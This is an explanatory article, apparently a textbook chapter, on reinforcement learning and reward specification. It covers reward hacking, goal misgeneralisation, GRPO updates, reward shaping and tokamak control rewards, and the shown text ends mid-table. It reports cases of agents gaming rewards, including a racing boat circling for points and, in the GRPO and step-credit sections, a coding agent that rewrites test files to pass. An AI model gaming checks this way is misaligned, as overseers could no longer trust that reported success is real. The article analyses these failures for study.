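# Reinforcement learning from feedback in complex processes, and specifying rewards under uncertainty

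## Agents, processes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to take the actions that brought higher scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of programs trained this way that beat the best human players at Go and poker, steer balloons through the atmosphere and control the plasma in fusion reactors. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models skills such as mathematics and coding.

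Reinforcement learning needs only a score, not worked examples of the right answer, which makes it attractive for processes that nobody knows how to run perfectly. But somebody has to supply the score, and most of the difficulties in this field start there.

### The loop

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the process or, in most of the literature, the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent keeps an internal state that summarizes what it has seen so far. A rule called the policy (π), usually a neural network, maps that state to an action. The process responds with a new observation, which the agent uses to update its state before acting again. At each step, a reward function assigns a number to what happened.

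Take an invented case, a hall full of servers in which an agent sets the speeds of the cooling fans once a minute. It observes the fans' power draw, the load on the servers and the reading of one temperature sensor. Its reward in minute t is

rₜ = −Eₜ − c · max(0, Tₜ − 24)

where Eₜ is the energy the fans used in that minute, Tₜ is the sensor's reading in degrees Celsius, and c fixes how much each degree above 24 costs compared with energy.

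One run of the process from start to finish is an episode. Let it be a day here, so 1,440 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The E stands for an average over everything random in the process and the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explains, it balances rewards now against rewards later, and a value below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends. Choosing γ also means deciding how much later outcomes matter. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a reward an hour away counts for about 55% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away for about one two-millionth, so a fan bearing failure next month counts for almost nothing.

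The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) of reaching each next state given the current state and action, the reward function r, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The server hall is partially observable because a single sensor does not reveal the temperature at every rack.

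A classical temperature controller has a set point, say 24 degrees. It measures the error, which is the gap between the reading and the set point, and adjusts the temperature until the error is zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes a policy as a controller, but one that maximises expected discounted reward. Such a controller has no point at which it stops adjusting unless the reward defines one. If running the fans even slower would bring a higher return, the controller will favour doing so.

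A thermostat and a reinforcement learner can have the same objective, since a designer can set the reward to minus the squared error. Both can also fail when the target is measured badly, as when a thermostat with a misplaced sensor cools the wrong room. The main difference is that the thermostat follows one fixed rule, while the learner searches a huge space of policies for any that increase the reward.

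### What makes a process complex

In a board game the agent sees the whole board, gets an immediate reply and can lose a million times at no cost. Few industrial processes are like that. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, named nine obstacles:

- little data from a live system
- delays
- large numbers of variables and possible actions
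- constraints the agent must not break
- hidden or shifting conditions
- several aims, or poorly specified ones
- the need to respond in real time
- having only old logs to learn from
- operators' need to understand the policy

They then ran two leading algorithms of the time on four bodies in a physics simulator, from a cart with a pole on it to a walking humanoid, and gradually made the difficulties worse. Because the tests were simulated, we can learn more from them about the algorithms than about any actual plant.

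Coupling is the most obvious source of complexity. Every fan in the server hall moves air past several racks, so the best speed for one depends on the speeds of the others. The number of variables mattered less than one might expect. The algorithms mastered a four-legged body with 78 observed quantities and 12 controls faster than a walker with 18 and 6, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute to the four-legged body's greater stability.

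Delay makes it harder to work out which earlier action caused a later reward, a problem known as credit assignment. In the simulations, delaying rewards reduced performance less than delaying observations or actions. On most tasks, performance didn't drop much until the reward was delayed by 100 steps, but it dropped quickly for the humanoid, where it is less obvious which action earned which reward.

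The agent also cannot see some problems, such as wear in a motor, dirt building up in a vent or a sensor starting to fail. Final performance fell significantly when the researchers made simulated sensors freeze at an old value or drop out.

A live plant usually has no practice copy, so the agent experiments on the real equipment, where mistakes can do damage. The plant's logs contain few accidents to learn from, and operators often take the safety limits so much for granted that they never write them down.

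Better sensors and more data would ease most of this, but not the conflict between aims. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of a system are often unclear about what they want to optimise. The owners pick one metric, train an agent on it, and discover that they cared about other metrics when those get worse.

### The reward as a specification

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reward specification" to mean giving an agent its reward function. Anyone who builds a real application faces this problem, but Roy points out that many researchers never do, because they report results on benchmarks that come with a reward already written.

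It helps to keep two things apart. The intended objective is what the designer, or the people the process affects, want from it. The proxy reward is the number the agent in fact trains on. In the server hall the proxy is rₜ, but the operator also cares about hot spots and about wear on the fans. Her objective is closer to

uₜ = rₜ − a · Hₜ − b · Wₜ

where Hₜ is how far the hottest server exceeds its safe temperature and Wₜ is the wear on the fans in that minute. No instrument in the hall measures H, and she would struggle to put numbers on a and b.

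A difference between r and u is a specification error only if it changes which behaviour scores best. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated processes. They sort specification errors into three kinds and illustrate each with a traffic example.

Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and scores its traffic system on travel time and on acceleration, which burns fuel. If the penalty on acceleration is too small, the reward covers both goals but weights them wrongly. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting. The same thing happens in the server hall if c is too low.

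Or the city might decide that congestion means low average speed, and reward high average speed instead of short commutes. Pan and colleagues call this use of the wrong measure an ontological error. Average speed can stay the same while commutes get longer. If two cars each drive 10 kilometres at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h and each trip takes 12 minutes. If one drives at 10 km/h and the other at 90, the average speed is still 50 km/h, but the average trip takes 33 minutes. Pan and colleagues also use the term for rewards that leave out an aim altogether, such as the server hall reward with its missing wear term.

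Finally, the city may measure speed only on the highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. The measure is sound for the roads it covers, but its scope is too narrow, so a policy can score well by pushing congestion onto local streets. Relying on a single temperature sensor is also an error of scope. An agent can keep the fans near the sensor running and slow down the rest, so that the sensor reads 24 while the racks at the far end overheat. The reward goes up because slower fans use less energy. A fan's power draw rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a 20% cut in speed saves about half the energy.

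### CoastRunners

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended objective. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

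The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly and found a policy that earned more reward than racing. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as reward shaping, meaning extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning, and observes that here it changed which policy was best. Dharna and colleagues add that one can't judge such a reward by reading it. Points for objects along a path seem a sensible way to reward following the path, but they can fail to do so if the objects reappear. With the targets laid out a little differently, or no lagoon, the same reward might well have produced a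 boat that raced. The error is in the combination of reward and process, so a designer who checks only the reward can miss it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites an earlier case than CoastRunners. In 2002, an evolutionary algorithm produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of having its own oscillator. But the CoastRunners boat is easy to picture, and anyone who has watched a race can see the difference between what the researchers wanted and what they rewarded.

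### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. It received positive reward for correct spheres and negative reward for wrong ones. During training, it was accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot too, navigating the obstacles skilfully. It kept accumulating negative reward and did worse than if it had stood still, even though it could observe the reward.

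This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal, one that happened to match the intended goal throughout training. By contrast, the agent failed in the ordinary way when the researchers flipped its view upside down and it got stuck.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another clear example, from a platform game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

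The two failures can be told apart by checking the reward during the bad behaviour. The boat's reward was above human level while it burned, whereas the sphere-hunter's reward was falling. A better reward would have fixed the boat, but the sphere-hunter needed more varied training. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training helped in a small grid world where agents gained reward for apples, lost reward for colliding with monsters, and got no reward for shields, which gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept hoarding shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

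How training levels are chosen also seems to matter. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

Training an agent on a new goal may not erase an old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a different object. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents trained on both goals often still preferred features of the first. Brown and Young chose the question because developers also train language models in several stages,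 but results from toy mazes are limited evidence.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together, when a designer writes an imperfect reward and the agent then generalises badly from it. The server-hall agent could have both faults. Its reward omits hot spots, and if it trained only in winter, it may have learned to keep the fans slow whatever the sensor reads, because slow fans coincided with cool servers during training.

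### Uncertainty about the process and about the reward

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a reinforcement learner starts without fully knowing how the process responds to actions or what reward each action brings. For the agent, these are nearly the same sort of ignorance, because it can learn about both by trying an action and seeing what follows.

The agent can learn rₜ to any precision by trying actions, but it cannot learn from those trials whether the person who wrote the reward function chose the right one. Reward uncertainty means not knowing which of several reward functions is the intended one, and running the process for longer does not reduce it.

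A standard tool for uncertain processes shows the separation well. In a robust Markov decision process, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues discuss, the designer specifies a whole set P of ways the process might behave, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them:

J(π) = inf over p in P of Eᵖ[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here "inf" means the lowest value. The formula allows for many possible p but only one r. An agent that solved it perfectly for the server hall would cope with heat waves, failing fans and sudden surges in load, but would still neglect the far racks.

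A week of measurements would probably show how fast the hall heats up when the load doubles, which is a question about the process. But the agent can only learn from the operator, directly or indirectly, how many extra kilowatt-hours she would be willing to use to keep one distant rack two degrees cooler, because that is a question about the reward.

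## How feedback on actions becomes learning

A reward changes an agent's behaviour by changing the adjustable numbers inside its policy. For a very small policy, one can work out the change by hand. Training a language model applies much the same arithmetic to billions of these numbers.

### One update

Cut the server hall down to a single decision. Once an hour the agent chooses slow fans or fast fans, and at the end of the hour it receives a return, which the operator has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and picks slow fans with probability

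p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Training starts at θ = 0, so p is 0.5.

Policy-gradient methods move θ in whichever direction raises the expected return J. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes the simplest of them, called REINFORCE. With a baseline b subtracted from the recorded return R, its formula is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R − b) ]

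The term ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely. R − b is the return minus the baseline, which is often an average of other returns. The update moves θ in that direction if R − b is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Suppose slow fans bring a return of 1.0 and fast fans 0.6, the baseline is 0.8, and the step size, which scales every change, is 0.5. The agent happens to choose slow fans. For this policy ∇ log π is then 1 − p, or 0.5, so θ rises by

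0.5 × 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.05

and the probability of slow fans goes from 50% to about 51.2%. If the agent had chosen fast fans instead, ∇ log π would have been −0.5 and R − b would have been −0.2. The minus signs cancel, so θ would again have risen by 0.05. The agent learns the same thing from a good choice as from a bad one.

Without the baseline, every return here is positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. Choosing slow fans would raise their probability to 56.2%, and choosing fast fans would raise theirs to 53.7%, even though fast fans are the worse option. The agent still learns to prefer slow fans because choosing them changes θ by a larger amount. The average change in θ is 0.05 with or without the baseline, but the baseline removes the swings back and forth.

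At this rate, slow fans take between 65 and 70 updates to reach 90%. Each reward has only a small effect, but a habit forms because the same kind of action repeatedly earns more than the baseline.

### When the recorded number is wrong

Now suppose that slow fans let the far racks overheat. With a well-placed sensor, the return would have been 0.4, R − b would have been −0.4, and the probability of slow fans would have dropped to 47.5%. But the hall's only sensor is in the wrong place and reads 24 degrees, so the recorded return is 1.0 and the probability rises to 51.2%, just as it would have in a cool hall.

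The formula uses R as given, so an incorrect sensor reading changes the policy as much as a correct one of the same value. The same is true of scores from a person, or from a model trained to imitate people's judgements.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, acknowledges that all current methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable in very complex tasks. Its example is PRM800K, a collection of human labels on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. About 20% of the labels are wrong, even though careful, well-trained annotators made them.

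The harm from sensor errors depends on their pattern. Random errors unrelated to the agent's choices cancel out over many updates, so they only slow learning. But if a sensor reads too low whenever the agent slows the far fans, the errors push every update in the same direction, and more data makes the agent repeat its mistake more consistently.

### Value functions and the temporal-difference error

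The hourly decision was easy because its result came immediately and from a single action. Over a full day of 1,440 steps, a single baseline is crude because a return of −20 might be excellent for a hot afternoon but poor for a winter night.

Many methods therefore learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s onward under its current policy. A companion function, Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

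A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the policy usually does in that state.

With a value function the agent can learn before the day is over. After one step, which brings reward r and leads to state s′, it computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), compares the old estimate of a state's value with a slightly better-informed one. Suppose the hall is in a state with an estimated value of −20. The agent slows the fans and receives a reward of −0.3 for the energy used that minute. The hall warms to a state with an estimated value of −22. With γ = 0.99, δ = −0.3 − 21.78 + 20 = −2.08. The result was about two points worse than expected, so the algorithm lowers the probability of slowing the fans in that state and slightly lowers V(s).

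A single temporal-difference error covers only one step and relies on V for everything after that, so a poor V gives a poor learning signal. Waiting for the full return avoids this problem but adds random variation from the rest of the day. Generalized advantage estimation, which Zhang describes, sums the temporal-difference errors of successive steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. The closer a designer sets λ to 1, the more the estimate depends on what actually happened rather than on the value function.

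The agent learns V from the recorded rewards, so a bad sensor corrupts V too. If the far racks are overheating but the sensor reads 24, the agent can't distinguish the hall from a cool one and gives it the same high value. The temporal-difference error then passes that value back to earlier states, and the agent becomes more likely to take actions that lead towards the overheated state, well before the misread reward arrives.

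### Credit assignment under delay

With γ = 0.99, a consequence 500 steps later counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of an immediate one. In the server hall, 500 steps is a little over eight hours. If slowing the fans at midnight causes a failure at 8:20 a.m. that reduces reward by 100 points, the failure counts at midnight as a loss of about 0.66 points. The agent would therefore slow the fans if doing so immediately gained 0.7 points from saving energy.

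Setting γ to 0.999 raises the weight to about 61%. But the agent took 500 actions between midnight and the failure, and each of them now receives much of the penalty, though most had nothing to do with the failure. The algorithm can only identify the action that caused it by comparing many nights on which some actions were the same and others differed.

Zhang shows that even a log of observations, actions and rewards can leave open whether an action helped or hurt. In a version of his abstract example set in the server hall, an old controller ran the fans fast whenever the loading door was open and slow whenever it was shut. The log doesn't mention the door, and the hall never had a problem. Perhaps fast fans are always safe and slow fans fail when the door is open. Or perhaps slow fans are always safe and fast fans overload the power supply when the door is shut. Both explanations fit the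 log, but the fans should always run fast if the first is true and always run slow if the second is.

One can find out what a different action would have done by restoring the exact situation and trying it. This is possible in a simulator, or in a software sandbox if its makers save every hidden part of its state, but not in a running plant.

### The group-relative update

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and each action is a token (a word or piece of a word). Proximal policy optimization, long the standard method for training such models on feedback, trains a second network, the value function, alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this network is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of memory and computation. The value function is also hard to train because usually only the last token of an answer gets a score.

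DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has no value function. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in attempt i then gets the same advantage Aᵢ.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of the method. The model attempted each question 16 times, in batches of 32 questions. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to following the required format, and did not score the intermediate reasoning. Automatic checks called verifiers measured accuracy by comparing a final mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

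Suppose two attempts in a group of eight pass the tests for a programming task. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 if it is computed by dividing by the group size, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) does. Each pass gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58.

Suppose one of the passing attempts solved the problem and the other rewrote the tests. Both get +1.73. The six failures all get −0.58, though some may have been honest attempts with a small bug. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a flawed check can give a valid proof and a made-up argument identical scores. It also reviews evidence that such shortcuts can spread to other tasks.

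Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one in sixteen passes, it is +3.87. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when all attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So a task that is too hard to solve honestly has no effect on training until an attempt passes some other way, and that attempt then gets the largest advantage the method can give.

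Some developers leave out the division. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which a lone pass among eight attempts gets +0.875, while two passes get +0.75 each. This reduces the bonus for rarity, but an exploit still counts as a pass.

GRPO also limits how fast the policy changes in two ways. It stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once an update has moved it beyond a set ratio, and it usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. Neither mechanism distinguishes good passes from bad ones.

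### Sparse rewards and the temptation to add more

Rewards are sparse when most steps earn none. An agent that must make 20 correct two-way choices in a row before it earns any reward will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, all its returns are the same, so it has nothing to learn from.

The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for partial progress. The server-hall operator might add a bonus for every minute in which the temperature falls. But the agent can then collect bonuses by repeatedly letting the hall warm up and cooling it down.

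In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn both skills at once, they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

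Suppose the goal is far away, the circle has a radius of 30 metres, and each metre of progress earns one point. On every lap, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. It earns 60 points for moving closer and loses none for moving away, for as long as it stays upright.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

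F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to any reward function leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds if the process never ends, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy by the same amount and don't change their ranking.

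If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle agent gains 60 points riding toward the goal and loses them riding away, so a full lap adds no points. The target rewards in CoastRunners could not have come from a potential, because the boat finished each lap of the lagoon where it had started but with a higher score.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing further about the process, only bonuses of this form are safe, because any other bonus changes the best policy in at least one process. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular process, but the designer has to know that process well enough to be sure. Researchers have since found unsafe shaping in published rewards for self-driving cars.

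The guarantee covers only the best policy, and a half-trained agent may behave quite differently. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, a bicycle standing still 100 metres away collects a bonus of 100 − 99 = 1 point at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to exactly what it would have collected by riding to the goal. Standing still therefore has no advantage over riding, but an agent may take a while to learn this during training.

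The theorem shows that shaping preserves whatever behavior was optimal under the original reward. If that reward omits the far racks, the shaped agent will just learn to neglect them sooner.

### Outcomes or steps

Developers of language models face the same choice under other names. With outcome reward, a verifier or judge scores only the final result. With process reward, each step gets a score, often from a learned model called a process reward model.

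*DeepSeekMath* compared scoring only the outcome of a solution with scoring every step. When a reward model scored every step, each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores for the token's own step and all later steps. On a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring steps beat scoring outcomes on two benchmarks.

A year later, the same company dropped process rewards for its much larger reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the reasons from DeepSeek's report. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model required more resources. *DeepSeek-R1* did use learned reward models for questions with no checkable answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps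 of the final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong, since much depends on how the training algorithm uses the step scores. Zhang discusses PURE, a method whose developers attribute the problem to adding up the step scores. If a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last being a fatal error, the sum is 1.9. Adding ten harmless, obvious steps at 0.9 each raises the sum to 10.9, even though the error is still there. PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the solution stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds.

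Developers can also define a step's reward as the change it makes in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. *TRACE* (2026) credits this definition to Setlur and colleagues. This reward has the same form as Ng and colleagues' bonus, with the probability of success as the potential and no discounting. If the estimates stay fixed and the real outcome still decides the final reward, the model cannot gain extra reward by going in circles, even where the estimates are wrong. In practice, developers keep retraining the estimator or use its score in place of the real outcome, and either weakens the guarantee.

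A single score at the end has worked well enough for short answers, but learning from one gets harder as tasks grow longer. Zhang estimates that a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in a single response, while an agent that browses or programs may take from 10 to more than 100 turns. One software setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and does everything else right, a failing score penalizes all 64 turns equally.

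Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. He also cites experiments in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves because training could not separate useful actions from redundant ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-task agents, likewise treats credit assignment and step-level supervision as the central technical problem in training them.

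Most of the methods published in 2026 try to get step-level credit without paying people to label steps:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) waits until the outcome is known and then re-estimates how much each action contributed to it.
- *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) keeps the final outcome and adds two signals taken from the environment's responses along the way.
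- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for the step, and sets the mix by how improbable the model's response was under its own policy.
- *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic to predict success from each point in a task, and gives its predictions less weight where they seem unreliable.

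The gains are moderate. *From Outcomes to Steps* reports improvements of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five benchmarks and three underlying models. The method that mixes credit had the highest average success among those its developers compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They ran it on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. All these results come from developers testing their own methods. Zhang reviewed 69 papers but declines to rank them because their set-ups differ too much.

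On balance, the evidence favours adding some step-level credit once a task runs to dozens of turns, as long as the final outcome still takes precedence. But finer credit does not fix a faulty check. Suppose a programming agent works for 60 turns and at turn 41 edits the test file, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 100%. The plain group-relative update spreads the credit over all 60 turns, most of them ordinary work. A method that accurately measures each turn's contribution will give the edit 0.95 of the available credit, and the agent will learn to repeat it much sooner.

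## Combining several aims in one reward

The updates described so far all take the reward as a single number, but people who run a complex process usually want several things from it. Someone has to combine those aims into one number, and each way of combining them leads the agent to neglect something different. Fusion researchers have published exactly how they do this, including the constants, so we start with their work.

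### Steering a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Experimenters want to control the plasma's position, its shape and the electric current running through it. A vertically elongated plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows until the plasma hits the wall, unless the coils push it back in time.

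Engineers normally build a separate controller for each quantity in a tokamak's plasma, tune the controllers so that they do not interfere with one another, and redo much of the work for every new plasma shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained one neural network to do the whole job on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Ten thousand times a second, the network takes in 92 measurements of magnetic flux, magnetic field and coil current, and sets the voltage on each of 19 coil circuits. It learned in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, usually for one to three days, and then ran on the machine without further training. In a test that covered the main phases of an experiment, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape. The researchers had considered 5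 kiloamperes and 2 cm reasonable targets.

The reward is used only during training, when the simulator computes it from the exact state of the simulated plasma. It can therefore include quantities that no sensor on the machine measures directly. In the server hall, a good simulator could likewise compute H, the overheating of the hottest server, even if no sensor measured it directly.

### Turning errors into a score

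Nobody can add centimetres to amperes, so the errors first need a common scale. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, who set out to make the TCV agents more accurate, describe how this works. For each aim, the designer picks a "good" error and a "bad" one, and a formula converts the actual error x into a quality between 0 and 1. In a simplified notation it is

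q(x) = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19^((x − good) / (bad − good))))

Any error at or below the good value scores 1. The bad value scores 0.1, and beyond it the score falls quickly towards 0.

For the plasma's shape, the original reward had a good value of 0.5 cm and a bad value of 5 cm. Tracey and colleagues also tried a narrower scale, from 0 to 2.5 cm. An error of 0.4 cm scores 1 on the original scale, so the agent gains nothing by reducing it, but it scores 0.77 on the narrow scale. An error of 5 cm scores 0.1 on the original scale and only 0.006 on the narrow one, where a small improvement hardly changes the score. A narrow scale therefore rewards the agent for reducing small errors but gives it little guidance while its errors are still large.

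The second step merges the qualities into one reward, using a function called SmoothMax:

SmoothMax = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the quality of component i, wᵢ is its weight, and α sets how much the weak components dominate. With α = 0, the result is an ordinary weighted average. With a strongly negative α, the result is close to the quality of the worst component, so the name is misleading for how these researchers use it.

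Suppose that current and position both score 0.9, shape scores 0.2, and the weights are equal. With α = −5, the two good components each get a factor of e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and the bad one gets e^(−1), or 0.368. The reward is then

(2 × 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.2 × 0.368) / (2 × 0.011 + 0.368) ≈ 0.24

The plain average is 0.67. The difference matters most when the agent changes something:

| Component scores | Plain average | SmoothMax, α = −5 |
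|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

An agent trained on the average can make up for a badly shaped plasma with an extremely accurate current. With α = −5, it gains much more by improving the shape. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve the other components. The last row of the table shows a slightly worse effect, where perfecting a good component lowers the reward because the formula gives a component less weight as it improves. This probably does little harm in a plasma, where progress on one aim mostly helps the others, but it could matter in a process where the aims conflict. Degrave and colleagues sometimes used a geometric mean instead, which would give 0.55 here and never falls when a component improves.

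SmoothMax only combines aims at a single moment. The return still adds up the rewards from every moment, so a good first half of an experiment can make up for a bad second half. Tracey and colleagues saw this in a task where the agent had to stretch the plasma, move it, and then change its boundary to a diverted shape, which steers particles leaving the plasma along chosen paths. The return levelled off at about 80 out of 100, when the agent could stretch, move and hold the plasma but could not produce the diverted shape. In the standard set-up, the agent needed several days of training to learn that last step.

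The agent can also choose anything the reward leaves unspecified. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only position and current, the agent made a plasma with low elongation, which removed the vertical instability. A more elongated plasma confines heat better, so an experimenter who wanted that benefit would have needed to include elongation in the reward. Leaving the shape unspecified helped in another experiment, where the researchers wanted two separate plasma "droplets" in the vessel. They rewarded only steady positions and rising currents, and the agent found shapes that stayed stable for the full 200 milliseconds.

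### Changing the reward

Tracey and colleagues first tried the narrow scale on a task in which the agent only has to hold a simple plasma still. Averaged over five training runs in simulation, the shape error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. They also tried starting with a wide scale and narrowing it during training, which ought to combine the advantages of both, but the error ended at 0.49 cm, not significantly better than the original. They suspect that the value function could not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward.

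A harder task was to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points, and then bring the points together. An X-point is a place where the field that shapes the plasma vanishes and the boundary can cross itself. Agents trained from the start on a reward with a narrow X-point scale had an average X-point error of 1.2 cm, compared with 0.67 cm for the original reward, and they typically failed to bring in the second X-point at the right place. Starting with the original reward and switching to the narrow one later reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Extra training without the switch reduced it only to 0.54 cm, so most of the gain came from the new reward. The current and shape were slightly less accurate than with extra training alone, although these differences were not statistically significant.

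Results on the real machine were less tidy. For the task of holding a plasma still, the shape errors were:

| Agent | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training software, narrow reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

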